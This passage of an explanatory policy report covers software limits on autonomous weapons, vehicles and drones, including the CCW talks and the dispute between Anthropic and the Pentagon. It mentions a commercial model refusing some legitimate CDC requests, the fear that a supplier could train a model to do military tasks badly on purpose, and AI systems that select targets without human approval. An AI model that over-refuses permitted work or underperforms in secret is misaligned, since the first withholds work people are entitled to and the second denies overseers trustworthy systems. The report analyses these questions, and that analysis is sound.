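1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

If it searches a larger area for longer and passes 2,000 vehicles, the chance is 86%. The software is the same in both cases, but the second commander could hardly claim to have taken every feasible precaution.

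### What the experts drafted in Geneva

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One protocol bans lasers designed to blind people. The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new protocol. They have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and in 2023 they asked a group of experts to write the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty.

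The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text*, the experts' draft of 18 December 2025, covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". It covers such a weapon even if a person specified the type of target beforehand.

The draft divides these weapons into two groups. It prohibits the use of any that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It permits the rest under conditions, the main one being "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To achieve this, governments should:

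- limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself
- stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention
- make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy or disable itself
- restrict its use to military objects within a defined area

None of these conditions requires a human in the loop. The third doesn't guarantee a human on the loop either, because a drone with a self-destruct timer would still meet that condition after losing contact with its operator.

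The prohibitions would also change little, since they cover weapons that nobody can use lawfully now. The conditions would add more, but most say only what governments "should" do. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) pointed out that the draft called for human control without clearly banning weapons that lack it.

The most useful provision for machines with software limits may have been a request that governments review any change to an existing autonomous weapon that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or attacks targets. This would have cleared up some of the uncertainty about how Article 36 applies to software updates.

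### What was left in September

The experts' last session ended on 4 September 2026. That day, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that three diplomats doubted there would be an agreement because of US and Russian opposition. The group did adopt a report by consensus, but only after cutting parts of the draft.

Delegates discussed the result a week later, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone. Panama regretted that some of the practical guidance on human judgement and control was missing, although Italy thought the report still had concrete measures. France said more work was needed on subjects the report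 left out, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on how far a weapon can change its own mission.

The Russian delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions or prohibitions. He said that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, and that such weapons could reduce the harm war does to civilians. He agreed that human control was important but wanted each country to decide what form it should take, which would let each government set the standard it has to meet.

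The United States was more positive about the report. Its delegate praised the definition of autonomous weapons and the paragraphs on human judgement, but she wanted more time to work out how existing law applies and when countries should review modified weapons. She also proposed that countries voluntarily exchange information about their current practices. These are reasonable subjects for experts to study, but they also give countries a reason to keep talking for years, and neither the United States nor Russia wanted the talks to lead to binding rules.

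Turkey didn't want binding rules either. According to a separate United Nations transcript, it said for the record that the report's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and shouldn't be read as requiring "constant direct human control" of a weapon.

In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch said the report didn't fully reflect governments' progress but was good enough to start negotiating a treaty.

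### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

Most governments wanted to move toward a treaty on AI weapons at the November Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed writing a protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who chaired the relevant committee, proposed 15 days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

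Løvold also reported that 163 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons on 29 October. According to Stop Killer Robots (2025), 156 had voted a year earlier to ask the Geneva group to finish its work "with a view to future negotiation". General Assembly resolutions aren't binding, so a government commits itself to little by voting for one. The campaign counted only 98 countries that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

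Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal then shrank. By Thursday evening, all its main provisions were in brackets, meaning that countries had not agreed on them. During Friday night, the plan for a protocol became a plan for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At around 2 a.m. on Saturday, delegates were considering a text under which they would "negotiate" an instrument including "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had disappeared.

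Løvold wants a treaty and bases some of his account on corridor conversations, but other reports agree on the outcome. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

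The Swiss have a point, because the earlier mandate was only for elements of an instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States can each still block a binding version in 2028.

Countries that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as other groups of countries did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of those treaties. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September against moving them elsewhere, because the CCW brings together countries with different security interests. A treaty without the main military powers might still influence them by making autonomous weapons less acceptable, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them. Governments would also need a way to check that others were complying.

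### One drone, several answers

China says it supports a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. A weapon apparently must have all five characteristics that China set out in 2018 and repeated in a 2022 working paper: it is lethal, operates without human control for its whole mission, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns by itself in ways that go beyond what people expected.

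*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) calls China's 2018 criteria for banned autonomous weapons technologically and logically implausible. It is hard to see why an army would want a weapon that met them, and its indiscriminate effects would make it illegal anyway. China can therefore support the ban without giving up any weapon it is likely to build.

The United Kingdom said in a 2022 policy paper that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". A person could meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting limits on its operation beforehand. The British position is therefore close to the Pentagon's, which requires appropriate human judgment but not approval of each attack. In September the UK welcomed the experts' report and asked for a new mandate with broad support, but did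 not call for a treaty.

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two rules that go further than existing law. The first would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The second would restrict other autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A bus that carries soldiers is a military target only while it does so. Hours later it may be full of civilians, and a drone looking for it may not be able to tell the difference.

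Suppose an army has a drone that can search a 5 km by 5 km area for half an hour and attack any tank it finds. Nobody approves the target. The operator can call the drone off while the radio link works, and a timer destroys the drone if it finds nothing. Its software doesn't learn during the flight. The army is also considering a version that would hunt enemy soldiers.

| Position | Drone that hunts tanks | Drone that hunts soldiers |
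|---|---|---|
| Geneva draft, December 2025 | Autonomous weapon, allowed with limits | No explicit ban, though governments "should" restrict use to military objects |
| China | Not "unacceptable", because people can stop it and it doesn't learn | Same answer |
| United Kingdom | Allowed if the limits give people enough involvement | Same test, but harder to pass |
| Russia | Existing law applies, and the army's government decides on the form of control | Same answer |
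| ICRC | Allowed with limits, because a tank is military by nature | Banned |

If the army told the drone to attack pick-up trucks because enemy fighters often use them, the ICRC's rules would forbid this too. The result under the British test would depend on who else drives pick-up trucks in the area. The result under China's position would probably not change, since the operator could still call the drone off.

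Existing law can also make an attack illegal without a new rule on autonomy. If the Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for propane tanks at a civilian petrol station, the attack was illegal whether a person or a computer chose the tank, unless the station was helping the Ukrainian army in a way that made it a military target.

The ICRC's best argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that software would have to recognise when a soldier has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight, and so is no longer a lawful target. It would have to do this within seconds, perhaps in smoke or at night. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage" realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. It also worries that police forces would use them, although human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort, and that criminals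 and terrorists would get hold of them.

A government that disagreed could argue that human drone pilots also often miss signs of surrender, and that a machine guarding a sealed minefield would rarely meet anyone but attackers. These arguments might justify an exception for a few fixed defences, but they are weak arguments for drones that look for soldiers in a town.

### Is "meaningful human control" the right standard?

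Campaigners and the ICRC want the law to require meaningful human control, under which a person must understand and direct a weapon's use of force and be able to stop it. One delegation at the Geneva talks argued that human control is also necessary to determine who is legally responsible for a war crime involving an autonomous weapon, according to another UN transcript. If nobody could have predicted what the weapon would do, it is hard to convict anyone of intending the crime.

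The experts in Geneva replaced this phrase with "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in their drafts. Governments can agree on the newer phrase more easily because they can have different contexts in mind. Human Rights Watch said it cared more about what the standard required than about which term the experts used. This seems right, since both phrases leave open the same practical details as the Pentagon's standard.

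Hepworth and colleagues criticise meaningful human control from the opposite direction, arguing that it assumes machines with little autonomy and leads to micromanagement. They propose "meaningful human command" instead, based on the way many Western armies already direct their soldiers. A commander explains the purpose of a mission, sets limits and decides how much risk is acceptable, and subordinates work out how to carry it out.

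This describes fairly well how an officer would use a drone that searches an area marked on a map. But armies give soldiers this freedom partly because soldiers understand what their commander wants, can refuse an illegal order and can go to prison for a crime. The paper accepts that machines meet several of the principles behind this kind of command only in some contexts. A drone that follows its orders literally could attack an ambulance that looks like a troop carrier, even if its commander never intended that.

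Davidovic finds a gap in both standards. International proposals call for human judgement when a commander deploys a weapon, but by then AI agents may already have made most of the judgements behind the attack. She considers a government ban on using such agents to combine intelligence and manage battles, but rejects it as unrealistic. The Geneva draft would not have closed this gap because, like the Pentagon's directive, it covers weapons but not software that recommends targets to an officer.

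### What the United States and China have agreed

The two countries agree most clearly on nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it later. But the agreement is a political statement with no means of enforcement. It also covers only the decision to use the weapons, so AI could still analyse warnings of an attack, as it could under the nuclear ban in the Senate committee's bill.

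After the November 2026 talks between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

The American account consists of Bessent's description and a remark by Trump that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails", which he didn't explain. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". That phrase is about AI in general and may express the same idea as Bessent's, but it doesn't confirm that Xi accepted a specific rule for military decisions.

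Even if both leaders meant exactly what Bessent said, "involved" is a weak requirement. An officer who approves each target is involved, and so is one who draws a box on a map and launches a drone to attack whatever tanks it finds there. Such an agreement would not require China to change its definition of an unacceptable weapon or the United States to change the Pentagon's directive.

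## Who can change the software limit?

Whoever controls a machine's software updates can usually change its limits, and for most cars and small drones that is the manufacturer. Military commanders decide which modes of a weapon their troops may use, but they often depend on a supplier for the code. In 2026 a dispute over whether a supplier could forbid some military uses of its AI reached two federal courts.

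A limit set by missing hardware is much harder to remove than one set by software. Mechanics would have to refit the older Teslas one by one, but a company can change a setting across its whole fleet over the internet, as Waymo did when it suspended freeway driving, and can reverse the change just as quickly.

A change of setting also leaves no visible sign. Two drones can look identical even if only one of them waits for an operator's approval. An arms inspector can count missiles, but she would need access to the drones' software to tell which one waits, and their owner could change the setting after she left.

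### Who has the power?

| Who | What they can change | What restrains them |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Almost any limit, by sending new code | Recalls, lawsuits and customers |
| Owner or operator | The settings the manufacturer offers | Traffic and aviation law, and loss of the feature |
| Regulator | What is legal, and indirectly the code | Courts, legislators and the need for evidence |
| Military command | Which modes troops may use | Its own directives, the law of war and Congress |
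| Software supplier | How its software behaves, and the terms of its contract | The customer's tests, and rival suppliers |

Some owners also change their machines' software without authorisation, which can be illegal and may disable a safety check without the manufacturer knowing.

Regulators in the United States don't approve a car's software updates in advance. In countries that apply UN Regulation No. 156, a manufacturer must track the software version of each system that regulators have approved, and it needs further approval if an update affects what they approved.

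A software supplier has less power if its customer can easily replace it. In April 2026 a Northrop Grumman test aircraft switched between three companies' software during a three-hour flight, according to the Lieber Institute. A supplier that insisted on a limit the Air Force disliked could quickly be replaced on such an aircraft.

### How DJI unlocked its drones

DJI, a Chinese company, is the world's largest maker of small drones. For about a decade, it used geofencing to keep them away from airports and other sensitive sites. Software on the drone compared its satellite position with a map and blocked it from entering a restricted zone unless DJI had unlocked the zone for the pilot.

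In January 2025 DJI removed this enforcement in the United States. Its app now shows the official map from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and warns pilots about restricted areas, but they can dismiss the warning and keep flying.

DJI argued that pilots are responsible for flying legally. It had introduced geofencing voluntarily, when regulators had few rules for small drones. The FAA has since introduced rules of its own, including Remote ID, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position. DJI had already made the same change in Britain and several European Union countries. Geofencing had also inconvenienced people such as firefighters, who could have FAA permission to fly and still need DJI to unlock the drone.

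These are reasonable arguments, but Remote ID helps the police find a pilot, while geofencing could keep the drone off the runway. Recreational drones that weigh less than 250 grams don't have to broadcast. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, thought the change could have a large effect on safety, especially among pilots who don't know the rules.

It is hard to tell whether he was right. The FAA received 411 reports of drones near airports in the first three months of 2025, about a quarter more than in the same months of 2024. But DJI made the change partway through that period, the reports rarely identify the make of drone, and many people had just started looking out for drones after a scare over mysterious ones in New Jersey.

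The FAA had never required geofencing, so DJI didn't need the agency's consent to remove it from its drones' software. Flying near an airport without authorisation is still illegal.

### How a regulator tightened a limit

In 2020 Tesla gave some drivers a test version of its Full Self-Driving software that could roll through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if it detected nobody nearby. Rolling through a stop is illegal. After two meetings with NHTSA officials in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall nearly 54,000 cars and disabled the function with a remote update. Tesla knew of no crashes that the function had caused.

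A recall is a legal process, and it can be completed without the car going anywhere. The manufacturer must report the safety defect to NHTSA, notify owners and fix the problem free of charge. NHTSA can order a recall but usually persuades the manufacturer to begin one. In either case, the manufacturer writes the new code.

Remote recalls work very well when the remedy is to switch something off. The update can reach almost every car within days, while many owners never bring their cars in for an ordinary recall. Remote recalls work less well when the software has to get better at something, as Waymo found with school buses.

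American rules also make it easy for a carmaker to loosen a limit. Tesla didn't need NHTSA's approval in 2024 when it stopped asking drivers to keep a hand on the wheel. If such a change proves dangerous, the agency has to gather evidence and seek a recall while people are driving with the new software.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic makes Claude, an AI model that can analyse documents, write code and carry out tasks using other software. American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for purposes such as offensive cyber operations and analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

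These restrictions existed only in writing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and couldn't alter a model or shut it down after delivery. Tesla has far more control over a customer's car.

Anthropic's ordinary commercial model has technical limits. In 2025 it refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon used a separate version whose monitoring software could not intervene.

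In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, because AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic said that giving up the restrictions would also betray its founding purpose.

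On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable" but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

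Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The next day, the military used Claude in the opening attacks on Iran, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer.

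### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws in early March. Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief that it therefore had to challenge the designations in two courts, one in California and one in Washington.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, had justified the designation in a four-page memo, warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. But in August the California court found that Anthropic had no such access, and that the government had largely stopped claiming it did. The court also noted that Michael had emailed Amodei about a contract the day after the designation to say "we are very close here".

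The court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had no authority to make contractors boycott the company. The court accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

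On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats the law was meant to address. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

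The Pentagon hasn't waited for the outcome. In September it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Should a supplier be able to say no?

The government's best argument is about accountability for war. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can do much about a company's chief executive. Officers also need to know before a battle that their equipment will work as intended. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses of a product the military depends on. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in one meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception. This would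 be a terrible arrangement during a missile attack.

Even without a remote switch, the government would still have some reason for concern. Anthropic trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon would want those versions as the technology improved. A company that objected to a use could train the next model to do it badly. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but tests can miss problems. Judge Neomi Rao said at the hearing in May, "This is a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

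Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows how its product fails and should be free not to sell it for a job the product can't do safely. Anthropic didn't ask to approve individual operations under its ordinary terms. Military officials who disagreed with its limits could buy a different model, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Allowing "any lawful use" is also a weak safeguard for autonomous weapons, because neither American policy nor international law requires a person to approve each attack.

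Both arguments are strong, but they support different conclusions. An elected government should decide how its forces fight, and a supplier shouldn't be able to interfere with a weapon in the middle of a battle. But neither point gives the government a right to every company's product on its own terms, or a good reason to stop an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude in its civilian business. The fear of hidden sabotage applies to every supplier of black-box models. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted the government's concession that Claude was no riskier than any other such model, which left distrust of Anthropic as the government's remaining reason.

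If Amodei was right about Claude's reliability, changing suppliers won't necessarily solve the problem. The Pentagon would still have to show that the replacement model could choose targets well enough, because a contract allowing it to do so isn't evidence that it can.

### What the June memorandum changes

Trump's memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, tells national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum also ordered the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons.

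The wording leaves some doubt about whether approval would allow a company to disable a system or only to modify it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) supports the looser reading, since it says nobody may disable, degrade or modify such a system "without prior approval".

The rule covers what a company is able to do, so a promise not to use a remote shut-off would not be enough, even in a contract. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* summarises the rule as "no kill switches". To remove the capability, the Pentagon would have to run the software on computers the company can't reach and control the updates itself.

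As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. They can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each exception to two of the president's advisers. Crowell & Moring expects these policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026).

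The rule wouldn't have settled the dispute with Anthropic, because Anthropic had no means of disabling the Pentagon's models. Hegseth's "any lawful use" order does more to remove limits that exist only in a contract. It is less clear what happens to limits that a company builds into a model before delivery. Suppose a supplier trains a model to refuse to pick human targets, and the Pentagon knows this when it buys the model. The supplier would have changed nothing after the sale, but the refusal would still prevent one use of the system. The memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable", which it defines as letting people shape a system's internal behaviour, so the Pentagon would probably want the ability to train the refusal away.

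The rule makes military sense, because a manufacturer that switched off a drone during a battle could leave soldiers undefended. But the rule also slows down a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault, because the supplier would first have to persuade the government to let it act.

Under the memorandum, the Air Force can still require its uncrewed fighters to wait for an operator's order. But if it wanted to drop that requirement, a supplier would have very little power to stop it. The remaining checks would be the Pentagon's own reviews, the law of war and Congress.

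Congress may find it harder to learn about such a change. On 20 November Trump ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, and to withhold communications that the government considers privileged, according to Crowell & Moring.

### Making a limit harder to change

Engineers can make a software limit harder to remove, whoever holds the power to change it.

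A hardware interlock is a physical barrier, such as a switch that keeps the firing circuit open until a person closes it. A software update can't bypass it if the circuit is fully separate from the computer. The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine shows what can happen without one. Earlier models had hardware that blocked the beam when the settings were unsafe, but the Therac-25 relied on software for this. It gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and several of them died.

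But an interlock doesn't ensure that the person who closes the switch understands the situation. In 2003 a Patriot officer readied his launchers without realising, by Hawley's account, that they would fire. Interlocks are also awkward on an uncrewed aircraft, which has nobody aboard to close the switch. If the operator closes it by radio, the command passes through software again. If the ground crew close it before take-off, they have approved the attack before the aircraft has found a target.

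Software signing stops a machine from accepting code that outsiders have altered. The developer uses a mathematical function to compute a short fingerprint of the code, then signs the fingerprint with a secret key. The machine has a matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them. If anyone changes the code, its fingerprint no longer matches the signature, and the machine rejects it.

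A signature shows who approved the code, but not whether the code is safe. Anyone who has the secret key, including a thief, can still remove a limit. Unless the machine blocks downgrades, it might also accept an old version with a known fault, because that version's signature is still valid. If the switch for automatic fire is in an unsigned settings file, signing the rest of the code won't protect it.

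Engineers can require two people to authorise a change. Suppose each would wrongly approve 5% of dangerous changes, independently of the other, and is available 90% of the time.

| Approval needed | Dangerous changes approved | Enough officers available |
|---|---|---|
| One officer | 5% | 90% |
| Both of two officers | 0.05² = 0.25% | 0.9² = 81% |
| Any two of three officers | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7% | 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ ≈ 97% |

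Requiring two out of three signatures is a good compromise if the officers think independently. If they all rely on the same briefing, or work for a general who wants the change, the second signature may add almost no protection. A stronger arrangement would require signatures from both the Pentagon and the supplier, but then the supplier could block changes the Pentagon wanted, which is the kind of power the government objected to in Anthropic's case.

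A tamper-evident log records each change of setting along with a fingerprint of the previous entry. If someone edits an old entry, its fingerprint no longer matches the one in the next entry. They could recalculate every later fingerprint to hide this, so an independent body needs to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint.

The log can't prevent a change or record one that bypasses it. An attack drone may also destroy its log when it explodes, unless it has already sent a copy, which it can't do while its link is jammed. The Lieber Institute says frequent remote updates make it hard to keep such records current. Even a perfect log is useful only if someone outside the unit that changed the setting is allowed to read it.

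## Will human-in-the-loop limits last?

Human approval will probably last for nuclear weapons, where a mistake could be catastrophic and leaders want to keep control. It is much less likely to last for cheap drones that fight under heavy jamming, since Russia and Ukraine have already tested some that choose their own targets. An army can also weaken human approval without abolishing it, by letting each approval cover more targets.

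### Why armies might drop it

Many people who study autonomous weapons expect competition to push armies to give up human approval even if they would rather keep it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) calls for a ban partly for this reason.

Speed may matter most to whether human-in-the-loop limits last. A remotely controlled weapon has to wait while the operator decides and her command travels back. According to Altmann's *Verification Is Possible* (2024), this delay could make an army lose the target or even the weapon when it fights an equally capable enemy.

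An autonomous weapon also needs no radio link, which an enemy can jam or use to find it. This has mattered a lot in Ukraine, because autonomous guidance that aims worse than a pilot can still hit more often if the pilot's link keeps failing.

Armies may also run out of operators. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the podcast 80,000 Hours in December 2025 that armies would probably fight with large swarms of cooperating drones within several decades. If a swarm found 10,000 targets in ten minutes and each took 30 seconds to check, one operator could check 20 of them in those ten minutes, so the army would need 500 operators. Cheap drones make such swarms affordable, and Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* notes that an army can lose these drones at little cost.

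Finally, an army may fear that its rival has already switched. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, said the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if it faced "a competitor who is more willing to delegate authority to machines". In CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), Scharre describes how rivals could hand over control in steps. One side's swarms overwhelm human defenders, the other side responds with more autonomy, and eventually people can't supervise everything the machines do and have to trust them.

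This argument is convincing for defence, but American policy already allows automatic defences against missiles and drones. A country facing an autonomous swarm needs to shoot it down quickly, and it can do so without letting its own drones hunt for soldiers. The case for automating attacks depends more on jammed links, a shortage of operators, and targets that might escape while someone decides.

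An army that has an automatic mode also might not leave it on. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that about 40 militaries have had weapons with some kind of automatic mode since the 1980s. Scharre says that militaries have not widely used the automatic modes of their air defences in war. The US military also restricted Patriot after the system made mistakes in 2003.

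Autonomous attack drones could spread much faster than those air defences did. Altmann and Sauer pointed out in 2017 that autonomy is mostly software, which people can copy or steal, and that, unlike a nuclear weapon, it needs no rare materials. The drones that attacked Zaporizhzhia used a cheap computer that is easy to buy.

### Two rivals and the cost of accidents

A simple game shows how two countries could both drop human approval even though each would be better off if both kept it. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

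| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A drops approval | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A and B face what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by dropping approval whether B keeps it (4 instead of 3) or drops it (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both drop approval and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both kept it.

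If autonomous weapons sometimes have accidents, such as attacking their own side, any country that drops approval has an expected loss of *c* points from its score. Dropping approval then gives A 4 − *c* instead of 3 if B keeps approval, and 2 − *c* instead of 1 if B doesn't. In both cases, A does better by keeping approval when *c* is more than 1.

The expected damage, *c*, is the chance of a serious accident multiplied by the damage it would do. If the damage is 20 and the chance is 10%, *c* is 2, so both countries keep approval and get 3 each. If engineers then reduce the chance to 4%, *c* falls to 0.8. Both countries drop approval and get 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 each, so they are worse off even though the weapons are safer.

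A country that holds back only because autonomous weapons are unreliable has made a much weaker commitment than one that rules them out permanently, because its restraint will weaken as the weapons improve.

The model leaves out Work's worry, because dropping approval gains A one point whatever B does. To include it, suppose that a country which keeps approval against a rival that has dropped it gets 0 instead of 1. If *c* is 1.5, the scores become:

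| | B keeps approval | B drops approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 2.5 |
| A drops approval | A gets 2.5, B gets 0 | A gets 0.5, B gets 0.5 |

Each country now does best by copying the other. If both keep human approval, each gets 3, but a false rumour that one has switched could lead both to switch and get 0.5 each. A reliable way for each to check what the other is doing would therefore be very valuable.

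Checking would also help in the original game if the countries played it repeatedly. A country that dropped approval would gain one point at first, but it would lose one point in every later round if its rival responded by dropping approval too. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can tell that the country dropped approval.

The model also counts an accident's harm only against the country that caused it, though the other side may suffer just as much. Altmann and Sauer worry that two swarms close to each other could mistake something like a glint of sunlight for an attack and start a war before anyone could intervene. They compare this to a biology textbook whose price reached $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011 because two sellers' pricing programs kept reacting to each other. Stock exchanges can halt trading when programs misbehave, but Scharre points out that nobody can call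 a timeout in a war. Because a country doesn't suffer all the harm from an accident it causes, it will take more risk than is good for both sides.

Real armies have more than two choices. People also make deadly mistakes, so *c* should count only the extra accidents caused by dropping human approval. If machines eventually made fewer mistakes than people, *c* would be negative.

### Why armies might keep it

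Commanders have selfish reasons to want control of their weapons. Horowitz told Schneider that nobody wants weapons to work more than militaries do, because their soldiers' lives depend on them. Even Altmann and Sauer accept that the risk of destroying friendly forces at machine speed gives armies a reason to keep people involved. Scharre thinks the loss of trust in Patriot after its mistakes in 2003 was worse for the military than the shootdowns themselves.

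But this is an argument for reliable weapons, and human approval is only one way to get them. Horowitz finds the ethical objections "not that persuasive" if a weapon hits its target better than a tired 18-year-old would and a person remains accountable for using it. A commander can be accountable for launching a drone without approving each target, so legal liability doesn't guarantee that the approval step will last.

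Scharre gives a better reason for keeping people in charge during a crisis. Soldiers can follow an ambiguous order, such as to defend themselves without starting a war, and he doubts that AI would understand the consequences as well as they do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, replied that today's chatbots seem able to reason about context and could learn to be cautious. If she is right, this argument will also weaken as AI improves.

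Ramos, the former Ranger, thinks machines will never have the judgement that ground combat requires, even with more data and computing power. He may be right about today's systems. But AI has done many things that people once said it never would, so a rule that depends on his prediction might not last.

Some objections to autonomous weapons would apply even if the weapons worked perfectly. Altmann and Sauer argue that letting an unaccountable algorithm decide to kill someone violates human dignity. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, has called the autonomous targeting of people a moral line that nobody should cross. Sauer (2021) concludes in *Stepping back from the brink* that the ethical objection and the risk of escalation together outweigh the military benefits.

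Public opinion may help keep the limits in place. Altmann and Sauer cite a representative poll in which most Americans opposed autonomous weapons, 40% of them strongly. But voters might change their minds in a war if they thought requiring human approval was getting their own soldiers killed. Some governments also care less about human control than others. A Russian diplomat told the United Nations in 2023 that many delegations gave it priority but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different", according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*.

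### Why carmakers face different pressures

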